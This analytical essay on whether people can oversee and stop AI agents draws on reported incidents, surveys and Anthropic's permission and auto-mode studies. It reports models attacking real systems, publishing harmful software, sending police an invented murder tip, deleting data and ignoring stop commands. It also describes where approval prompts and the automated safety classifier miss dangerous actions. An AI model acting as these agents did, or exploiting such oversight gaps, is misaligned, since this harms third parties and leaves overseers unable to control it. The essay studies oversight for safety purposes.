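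In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Another, Claude Mythos 5, put harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

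The October report concerned less skilled behaviour. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes how, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave none. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions had barred it from logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, among other things, but not from submitting forms.

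Whether these events were foreseeable depends on the description, the person and the date.

| Description | Who could have foreseen it | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 puts harmful software in a public repository and 15 systems install it | Probably nobody | Not before it happened |
| A model in a break-in exercise attacks real systems because it has internet access | Anthropic and its testing partner | When they set up the exercise |
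| A Claude model takes risky steps that nobody authorised in order to finish a task | Anthropic, and readers of its reports | February 2026 at the latest |
| A model invents a witness statement about a real murder | Probably nobody | Not before it happened |
| A model trying out tasks on real web pages sends false information through a form | Whoever wrote its instructions | When they wrote them |

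In September, Anthropic said that its testing before release "did not anticipate" the break-ins. That testing had never included an exercise that had no solution within its scope and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. Anthropic also said it had described milder forms of the same misbehaviour in earlier reports on its models. Defenders will quote the first statement and critics the second, but the two are compatible, because Anthropic could know about this type of misbehaviour without anticipating these particular events.

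Outsiders could have foreseen the break-ins fairly early, in the broadest terms. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* covers a report of 11 February in which Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had sent emails without permission and taken risky actions in coding tasks. But that report came too late to warn anyone outside the company about the January incident, which involved an early version of the same model.

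For Anthropic and its partner, the intermediate description matters more, and they could have foreseen harm of that kind without any research on Claude. Anthropic says that it intended to isolate the exercises from the internet. Anyone who sets a model to break into computers has an obvious reason to keep it away from real ones, although isolation can also serve other purposes, such as preventing the model from looking up the answer. The description also suggests an effective precaution, checking the connection, and Anthropic itself believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. So the description was not made up to fit the outcome, and by the standard of reasonable foreseeability, Anthropic and its partner should have foreseen this type of harm. Other companies had a specific warning from 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment.

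The false tip came three days before that disclosure, but again nobody needed the disclosure to foresee the problem. The person who barred purchases and destructive submissions had evidently thought about what a model might do to real websites. Many websites have forms, and a model that makes up its own tasks will probably also make up what it types into them. Blocking all submissions, or using copies of the pages, would have prevented the tip.

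Anthropic also had a later chance to limit the consequences. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, ten weeks after the model sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". By 30 July, Anthropic knew that some of its tests had affected real systems, so it could reasonably have suspected that others had too. It later searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents, but a search for break-ins may miss a tip sent through a web form.

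Strict answerability applies whichever description one chooses. Anthropic arranged the tests, its models caused the harm, and it had an obligation to guard against such harm, so it owed the affected organisations an account. Its first account, in July, was that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation as too strong, after finding that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real.

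The account does not show that anyone was in control of the break-ins. No person took a turn between the models' actions, and the people who set up the tests were wrong about what the models could reach. They controlled whether the tests ran, and one more check could have given them control over where.

Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything. But an overseer can easily make the same mistake as the people who wrote the instructions, for example by telling an agent that it is working on a test copy when it has access to the live database. When Anthropic reran parts of the Claude Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, the model mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Since September, developers have had a published reason to check which database an agent can reach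 before starting it, and not to rely on the agent to notice the mistake.

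## Can an overseer step in soon enough?

A developer who foresees that the agent might overwrite the wrong invoices may simply plan to stop it if it starts. That plan depends on speed. The developer has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act while the harm can still be undone:

> time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm cannot be undone

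Both times are measured from the moment the danger arises. The time to act lasts until the stop takes effect, so it continues after the overseer presses Escape if a command has already reached a remote database.

When a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and its backups, an overseer had at most nine seconds to step in. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 publicly reported failures of AI systems, from chatbots to coding agents. In 60 of them, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. The AI system was leading the work in 54 of those 60, compared with about a third of all the incidents. The counts include only publicly reported failures, so they do not show how common such failures are.

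In one of the 60 cases, a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone phrased the request as routine administration. The log recorded the export only once the data had left, so even an overseer who read every line immediately would have been too late to stop it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) uses the phrase "notification rather than control" for asking a person about an irreversible action after it has happened.

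### Buying time

People can only think so fast, so it is often easier to give the overseer more time to step in. A company can make an action reversible, for example by having the agent write corrected totals in a new column and keep the old ones. It can add a delay, such as an outbox that holds every outgoing invoice for an hour. It can also keep a backup to roll back to, although restoring last night's copy also erases any legitimate changes customers and staff have made since.

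All of this has to be in place before the agent acts because, as Wang and colleagues point out, whether an action can be undone depends on what it left intact. In one of their cases, Google's Antigravity agent was clearing one project's cache when it deleted an entire drive partition. The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. In another case, an agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the person's place.

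Actions can also often be undone only for a limited time. A wrong invoice is easy to correct until the customer pays it, and a recycle bin that empties after 30 days helps only if someone checks it before then. Anthropic took ten weeks to find the false tip that its model had sent to the Philadelphia police. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason for such delays. A supervisor may see only the final output when the important event happened earlier, in a tool call or a delegated task, and another company may hold the logs.

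Few actions seem to be irreversible on their own. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of almost a million tool calls made through its public API were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified each call separately, so the estimate could miss harm that builds up over several calls.

### Three hundred actions an hour

Suppose an agent takes 300 actions an hour, one every 12 seconds, and a person needs 30 seconds to review each. An hour of the agent's work then takes two and a half hours to review. If the agent waits for each review, it slows down to 120 actions an hour. If it doesn't wait, the person falls steadily behind, finishing the review of the 60th action about 18 minutes after the agent took it, and of the 300th about an hour and a half after. The overseer might therefore catch a bad command in the first minute soon enough to step in, but get to an identical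 one later in the job too late.

| Human attention needed per hour of running | Every action reviewed | One action in fifty reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 2.5 hours | 3 minutes |
| Five agents | 12.5 hours | 15 minutes |

Five agents would need thirteen reviewers working without breaks. One person could manage the job by reviewing one action in fifty, but would miss most individual mistakes. If the reviewer chooses actions at random, they have a 2% chance of seeing the one command that overwrites last year's invoices. Even if the agent makes the same mistake ten times, the reviewer has only about an 18% chance of seeing it. Random checks are better suited to small harms that recur for weeks.

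Reviewing only the irreversible actions would be more efficient. If Anthropic's 0.8% figure applied to this agent, it would take two or three such actions an hour, and the overseer could review them in little more than a minute. But a person or a program would first have to pick them out from the other 297 or so before they took effect.

The reviewer also has to be available when a request arrives. If five agents each take five actions a minute and refer one in fifty, a request arrives every two minutes on average, and some will come while the reviewer is still reading an earlier one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer's attention as limited and reduced by fatigue, and argues that sending a reviewer too many actions can make oversight less safe.

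Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, a post on the Claude blog, quotes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who usually runs three or four Claude Code sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. He once left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., and it produced three pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. It did not matter that he took all night to notice them, because such changes take effect only when someone accepts them. The same delay might have mattered a great deal for anything else the agent was able to do overnight.

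### Six seconds in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Its safety driver had a working steering wheel and brake, like the instructor in a dual-control car. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash. The table combines the NTSB's account of the driver with its findings about the software, as reported in IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* and WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

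| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The car's radar detected Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road |
| The next 5 seconds | The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object |
| 1.2 seconds | The software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path |
| About 1 second | The driver looked back at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | The driver began to steer |

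The driver could not rely on the car to warn her of the danger. According to ISHN's *Self-driving Uber had six seconds to avoid fatal collision*, which covers the NTSB's preliminary report, Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic behaviour. Uber relied on her to intervene, but had not designed the system to alert her when it determined that emergency braking was necessary.

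By a rough calculation, a car travelling at 43 mph needs about 26 metres to stop under hard braking, which it would otherwise cover in about 1.4 seconds. So to stop short of Herzberg, the driver had to brake at least 1.4 seconds before the car would have reached her. The driver looked up about 0.4 seconds too late to do this, even if she had reacted instantly. Someone who saw Herzberg when the radar detected her would have had about four and a half seconds to react. However, it was dark, and the radar data do not show when a person could first have seen her.

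According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the driver failed to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) reports that she had been operating the car for about 19 minutes when it crashed. The agency also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut safety drivers from two per car to one, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Braking that early would have prevented the crash even if the driver had reacted no faster.

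### An inbox in February 2026

The driver in Tempe noticed the danger too late. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, noticed what her AI agent was doing but couldn't stop it quickly. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to manage her email. It had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, so she connected it to a larger one. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026).

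The agent began deleting emails anyway. Yue said it had lost her instruction during context compaction, in which an agent condenses the earlier part of a conversation to make room for more, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). The test inbox was smaller and may never have triggered compaction, in which case those weeks of good behaviour could not have revealed the problem. Yue repeatedly told the agent to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post that IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* dates to 23 February. She had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and end the program there.

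Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted emails, and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says hundreds. Wang and colleagues call the deletions irreversible, but the AI Incident Database says only that the agent tried to delete emails.

Yue seems to have noticed, understood and decided quickly, and to have spent most of the time carrying out her decision. The agent deleted the emails one at a time, so when she reached the computer she was too late to save some of them but could still save the rest. At PocketOS, one call destroyed everything, so stepping in late could not have saved part of it.

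### What experienced users do

In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted in around 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. The more experienced users also let the agent run without manual approval about twice as often as newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and intervening when necessary.

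That may well be right, but other explanations also fit. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one when the agent asks, so they have less need to interrupt. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder jobs, that the default settings at the time pushed new users towards manual approval, and that software is unusually easy to check. The people who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who stop after ten.

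People's reasons for interrupting suggest that many interruptions were ordinary collaboration. In 32% of cases, people were supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of those corrections may have prevented damage, but the study does not show how many did, or how many harmful actions people missed or noticed too late. We therefore can't work out what share of dangerous commands a user caught from the fact that they interrupted 9% of turns.

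The length of the turns also matters. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. At the pace of the workload example, that is enough time for about four actions, which a person can follow. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, enough for about 225 actions. On Anthropic's public interface, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks involved a human in some way, compared with 67% for complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

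Vorwerck reports that by August 2026, after Claude Code made automatic review of actions its default, the agent was working nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The agent therefore gets through much more work before anyone has to look at it. The figure doesn't show how often users step in, because the interruptions seem to include the agent's own pauses for permission.

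### Whether "stop" stops anything

Yue's case shows that telling an agent to stop may not be enough. In an experiment reported in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), agents obeyed a request to stop in 28 of 120 trials, but they stopped in all 120 when the program running them enforced the stop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers put the stop mechanism outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with it. It also recommends milder options than shutting the agent down, such as slowing, pausing or isolating it.

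*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains why a mechanism outside the model can work. A language model only produces requests, which ordinary software then carries out. Whoever controls that software can revoke a password or close an account, whatever the model produces. Stopping the main agent may leave a subagent running, but if both use the same database password, revoking it locks them both out of the database.

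The software's own stop controls can have gaps, however. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents. Five can pause before an action to ask for approval. If the agent starts two actions at once and only the first needs approval, all five let the second go ahead during the pause. The second action may have finished before the person can answer, a gap that "no human reaction time, however fast, closes". In all six frameworks, an action already under way could also take effect after the software had reported the run as cancelled. When Khan tested real models on tasks designed to make the approval gap possible, it appeared in 215 of 1,200 runs. It did not appear on a benchmark of more natural tasks, because the models made their changes one at a time.

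The time to act also depends on who is allowed to stop the agent. Someone in finance may be the first to see that the invoices are changing, but if only the developer can stop the agent, phoning the developer adds minutes. Perez describes how California dealt with a similar problem after a refinery fire in 2012. Any employee may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. Letting anyone stop an agent is also risky. In the laboratory study by Shapira and colleagues, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and persuaded an agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator rights. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a way to halt high-risk systems in a safe state, but Perez notes that it does not specify who may order the halt or on what evidence.

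Perez also had two language models classify incidents from a public database. They classified roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept as cases where nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, the usual obstacle for informational, economic and societal harms was a lack of legal or institutional authority to order it. For physical harms and AI agents, it was usually a lack of technical means.

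Stopping an agent can itself do damage. Perez compares AI agents with chemical plants, where cutting the power abruptly can cause the gas release that operators want to prevent, so they shut the plant down in a fixed order. If the developer stops the agent after it has corrected 1,700 of 4,000 invoices, the company has two sets of totals calculated in different ways, and perhaps no record of which is which. A database transaction would prevent this, because it makes a group of changes take effect together or not at all, but it would not recall emails the agent had already sent or cancel tasks it had scheduled for the morning. The Singapore Consensus gives the job of reversing an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment in which it runs. That may be the company using the agent, the platform provider or both.

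### A stop button nobody presses

Early on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. The man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind people of the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes. The first accident shows that people can have a working stop button and not use it, though two accidents can't show that the campaign made the difference. Even trained professionals often fail to stop when they should. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to break off every such approach and try again.

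An overseer who never uses the power to stop an agent can still be in control of it. Most good supervision consists of leaving things alone. A driver on an empty road controls the car without touching the brake, because the driver would brake if someone stepped out. The Uber safety driver also had a brake, but while she was looking at her phone, she would not have used it in time if someone had stepped out.

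She controlled whether she watched the road, but that did not give her control of what the car did while she looked away. One could object that people blame her because she was in control all along and failed to exercise it, but her control over whether she watched may be enough for blame.

It is hard to tell from the outside whether an overseer would step in. Until the last few seconds, the car's driving record might have looked the same with an attentive driver. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether overseers detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, and whether they can restore what the agent changed. A company could do this with unannounced drills on a test copy, measuring the time from the first sign of trouble until the last subagent halts. If the drill takes forty seconds and a deletion takes nine, the stop button gives the developer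 no control over deletions. It may still give them control over invoices that wait in an outbox for an hour, even if they step away briefly.

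## Does approving an action amount to controlling it?

A permission prompt removes the problem of speed, because the agent waits until someone answers. If the agent asks before it overwrites last year's invoices, the developer can take an hour, phone the auditors and then refuse. But the agent will also go ahead if the developer approves carelessly. Whether the developer controlled the overwrite therefore depends on how they came to approve it.

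### The refusal test

One test of whether a person controlled an action by approving it is whether they would have refused if the request had been dangerous. If they would have approved any request, their approval gave them no control. This test has the same form as the conditionals that define tracking, but is applied to a person instead of a sensor.

Someone who refuses everything would pass the test, so it should also require the overseer to approve most harmless requests. A single imagined refusal proves little, because some commands are so blatantly dangerous that almost anyone would refuse them. The test should therefore measure how often the overseer would refuse the dangerous requests that are likely to come up, which gives a rate rather than a yes or no.

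A log of approvals cannot show that rate, because a developer who reads sixty harmless requests before approving them leaves the same log as one who approves them unread. Asking people is easier, and their answers are fairly encouraging. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. In that group, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skim them, and 21% approve by default. But 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. One interviewee, who described an agent that asked to delete the whole C drive, asks agents to explain deletion requests and, if the explanation is good, prefers to do the deletion by hand. Someone with that habit could pass the refusal test.

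But a developer who reviews an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. Reviewing the code would not reveal the overwritten invoices, because the overwrite changes the database, not the code.

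Of the surveyed developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. This doesn't show that knowing about the risks makes people careless, because people who approve loosely may run into more incidents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the requests they still had to approve.

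### Why a high approval rate proves little

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, and a good overseer would approve them, so the high rate alone doesn't show that users are rubber-stamping.

An overseer who approves fewer requests doesn't necessarily catch more of the dangerous ones. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and five are dangerous. A perfect overseer refuses those five and approves 99.5% of the requests. Someone who refuses 30 requests at random approves only 97%, but will most likely approve all five dangerous ones.

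Anthropic accepts that most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks the approval rate suggests that many users click by reflex. That may well be true, but the rate can't establish it. Finding out would require showing people a dangerous request and seeing whether they approve it.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic studied whether 1,053 professional testers would approve a clearly dangerous command. It hired them through a research vendor for what they knew as a coding study, and they worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

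The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions instead of a person. The check blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

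Requiring both the tester's approval and the check's would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers' mistakes overlapped with the check's, although people often defend human review on the grounds that humans and machines make different mistakes. At their overall rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the check missed. They caught six, so whatever made a command hard for the check seems to have made it hard for people too.

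The testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. If the invoice job needed approval for each of its sixty actions, the overwrite might well come up when only about one tester in twenty would have stopped it. The most obvious explanation is that people tire or get used to saying yes. But people who click without reading also reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic does not report whether it chose the moment of the swap at random, so part of the fall could reflect who was still being tested at that point.

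By the refusal test, most of these approvals gave the testers no control over the command. The result may differ for developers at work. The testers had no data of their own to lose, and a developer whose company depends on the database may read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, so they may have been more careful than usual. The swapped commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas a real agent's harmful action often looks like a sensible next step.

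Because each tester saw only one swapped prompt, the experiment cannot show whether everyone catches about one dangerous command in seven or whether one person in seven catches nearly all of them and the rest catch none. If the second is true, only a minority of overseers are in control, and a company would need to test its own developers to find out which kind it has.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) finds the main result believable and accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make agents safe. He also points out that the check still missed 11% of the commands, and he prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

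### Prompts and plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That probably explains part of the difference, but there are other reasons for it.

More plans may deserve rejection, because a safe plan can still be wrong. A developer who wants a small patch will reject a plan to rewrite the billing code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The three most common faults are easy to see in a plan.

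Plans are also easier to read than commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that prompts show commands but not their effects on the user's files. The developer who approved the "cleanup" script had this problem.

Refusing a prompt can also be a clumsy way to object. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between refusing one action and refusing an entire approach. Without that distinction, a developer who dislikes the agent's approach may approve the current, harmless command and then interrupt the agent to explain what they want. This would appear in the statistics as an approval, although the developer was paying attention.

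Finally, the figures come from people who chose how to work with the agent. Someone who asks for a plan first presumably wants to review it, and many people who dislike prompts have switched some of them off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing at least some shell commands to run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

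The plan figure rules out one simple explanation of the 3%, that people are generally reluctant to say no to an agent. They say no quite often when they can understand what they are shown and prefer an alternative. The figure does not show that they would notice a dangerous step in the middle of a plan.

### Missing the danger or leaning towards yes

An overseer can approve a dangerous command because they cannot tell it is dangerous, or because they have doubts and approve it anyway. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, separate these two problems with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people make decisions on uncertain evidence. In their terms, *sensitivity* is the ability to detect errors, and *response bias* is the tendency to report an error given the evidence for one.

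The usual measures need two rates. Let H be the share of dangerous requests that a person refuses, and F the share of harmless requests that they refuse. Then:

> sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
>
> response bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If d′ is 0, the person cannot tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. If c is above 0, they lean towards approving.

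Anthropic reported how often its testers refused dangerous requests (H, 13.6%), but not how often they refused harmless ones (F). To show why F matters, the table compares three imaginary developers with the same H as the testers but different values of F. The last two columns show what would happen if each developer kept the same sensitivity but had no bias toward approving or refusing.

| Developer | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c | Dangerous refused if c = 0 | Harmless refused if c = 0 |
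|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 13.6% | 0 | 1.1 | 50% | 50% |
| Ben | 3% | 0.8 | 1.5 | 65% | 35% |
| Chloe | 0.1% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 84% | 16% |

Ana refuses at random, so encouraging her to refuse more often would only make her refuse more of everything. She needs prompts that describe what a command will do. Chloe is good at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones but refuses only when she is nearly certain. She might catch most of the dangerous commands if refusing were easier or her manager minded delays less, but she would also refuse more harmless ones. In a job with sixty actions, refusing 16% of the harmless ones means about nine needless interruptions. When danger is rare and interruptions are disruptive, leaning towards approval is reasonable.

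The testers could have resembled any of the three. If they were like Chloe, they had more of the understanding needed for control than the 13.6% figure suggests, but didn't act on it. If they were like Ana, they had no basis for making the decision the prompt required.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports both rates. In its experiment, people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The agent took 18 actions, 11 that the assigned tasks required and seven that went beyond them. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse every action refused 59.6% of the excessive ones and 5.9% of the required ones. If the group is treated as one person, these rates give a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.7, so the participants could tell the actions apart fairly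 well and leaned only moderately towards approval.

Their task was easier in several ways. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, the recipient or the amount of money. More than a third of the actions went too far, whereas the testers had one dangerous command in a whole session. Participants also had only 18 prompts and spent about eight seconds on each. The results suggest that people can judge requests reasonably well when they understand them and expect some to be bad, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show which mattered most.

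An action can also go beyond the assigned task without being dangerous. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight and 12 let it buy $12 of travel insurance, although nobody had asked for either. Some of those 12 participants may have decided they wanted the insurance. If so, they were exercising control over the agent, even though the study counts the purchase as overreach.

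Yan asked another group to set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make those decisions during the day, and they approved two thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on every action individually. The study does not establish why, but it shows that a rule written beforehand gives no advance control if it only postpones the decision. Participants in all the groups reported feeling highly in control, so an overseer's feeling of control is poor evidence that they have it.

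### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, because an experiment with fake commands cannot show how much harm manual approval prevents in practice. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

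These percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. They therefore depend on what else the systems flagged. Suppose 63 sessions in each mode contained serious harm, and the systems flagged all of them. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the number of harmful sessions was the same.

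The users had also chosen their mode, because auto mode was not yet the default. People may have kept manual approval because they were working on live systems, where a mistake does more damage. Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to such systems. The comparison is a reason to doubt that manual approval prevents much harm, but it does not show that switching modes would have cut the harm by more than half.

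### Doctors and credit scores

Organisations were collecting approvals of this kind before coding agents existed. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna used a system that flagged claims when a test did not match the diagnoses Cigna would pay for. Cigna's doctors then signed off the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings.

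Under the refusal test, the question is whether a doctor would have rejected the denial if the patient had needed the medical test. The time taken is almost enough to settle this. A developer can recognise a harmless command in a second, but nobody can judge a patient's medical needs in 1.2 seconds without opening the file. So the doctors were gates, because the denials required their signatures, but they had little control over whether a particular denial was right.

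European law has dealt with a similar arrangement. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. A German bank refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA reported a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice said a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score can count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

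The ruling makes it harder to escape Article 22 by adding a person at the end of the process, the tactic that worried Green. Its test is how much the person's decision depended on the machine, which is slightly different from the refusal test. A loan officer could study every score carefully, follow every one, and still draw strongly on them. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), comes closer to the refusal test by treating oversight as effective only if human involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. A signature that would have been the same for every claim does not meet that standard.

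### Handing approval to an automated check

Whether Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default gave people more control or less depends partly on how the check works.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the mode. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve an action, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hidden instructions. The classifier first checks quickly for anything suspicious, then reviews what it flagged more slowly.

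The first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the second pass, those figures were 0.4% and 17%. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in exchange for fewer interruptions, as a tired developer might, but made that choice once for everyone. The figure for missed dangers comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) also tested an early version in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using tasks that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised.

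Anthropic later strengthened the check, partly by giving it more information. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the check now receives a record of what the command would discard. Some of its advantage over the testers may come from such information, which a better prompt could also give a person.

If control requires predicting each action and being able to stop it, auto mode reduces control, because the developer no longer decides which commands run. The developer may not hear about the dangerous ones either. When the check blocks a command, the agent usually looks for another way to do the job, and manual approval returns only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Auto mode takes some control from a developer who reads every request, but most of the testers did not have this kind of control to lose. A version that referred only irreversible actions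 to the developer might increase their control, since they would see a few important requests instead of sixty. Asaro's argument about weapons would still be an objection to the check if it decided on attacks, however accurate it was.

The tracking view leads to nearly the opposite answer. If the agent and its safeguards respond to a reason for stopping in 89% of cases instead of 14%, the system as a whole is more responsive to human reasons. It can still miss some of them, because the classifier that Anthropic described would not receive the court order to preserve the invoices if the order appeared only in a file the agent had read. Many of the reasons the classifier does respond to come from Anthropic, which supplies more than twenty default rules about what to block.

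Guidance control depends on the developer's own decisions, and auto mode leaves them fewer to make. Developers who compare the modes and choose auto mode have made a decision that can respond to reasons, and they can be responsible for what follows from it. They have decided much more than developers who never noticed that the default had changed.

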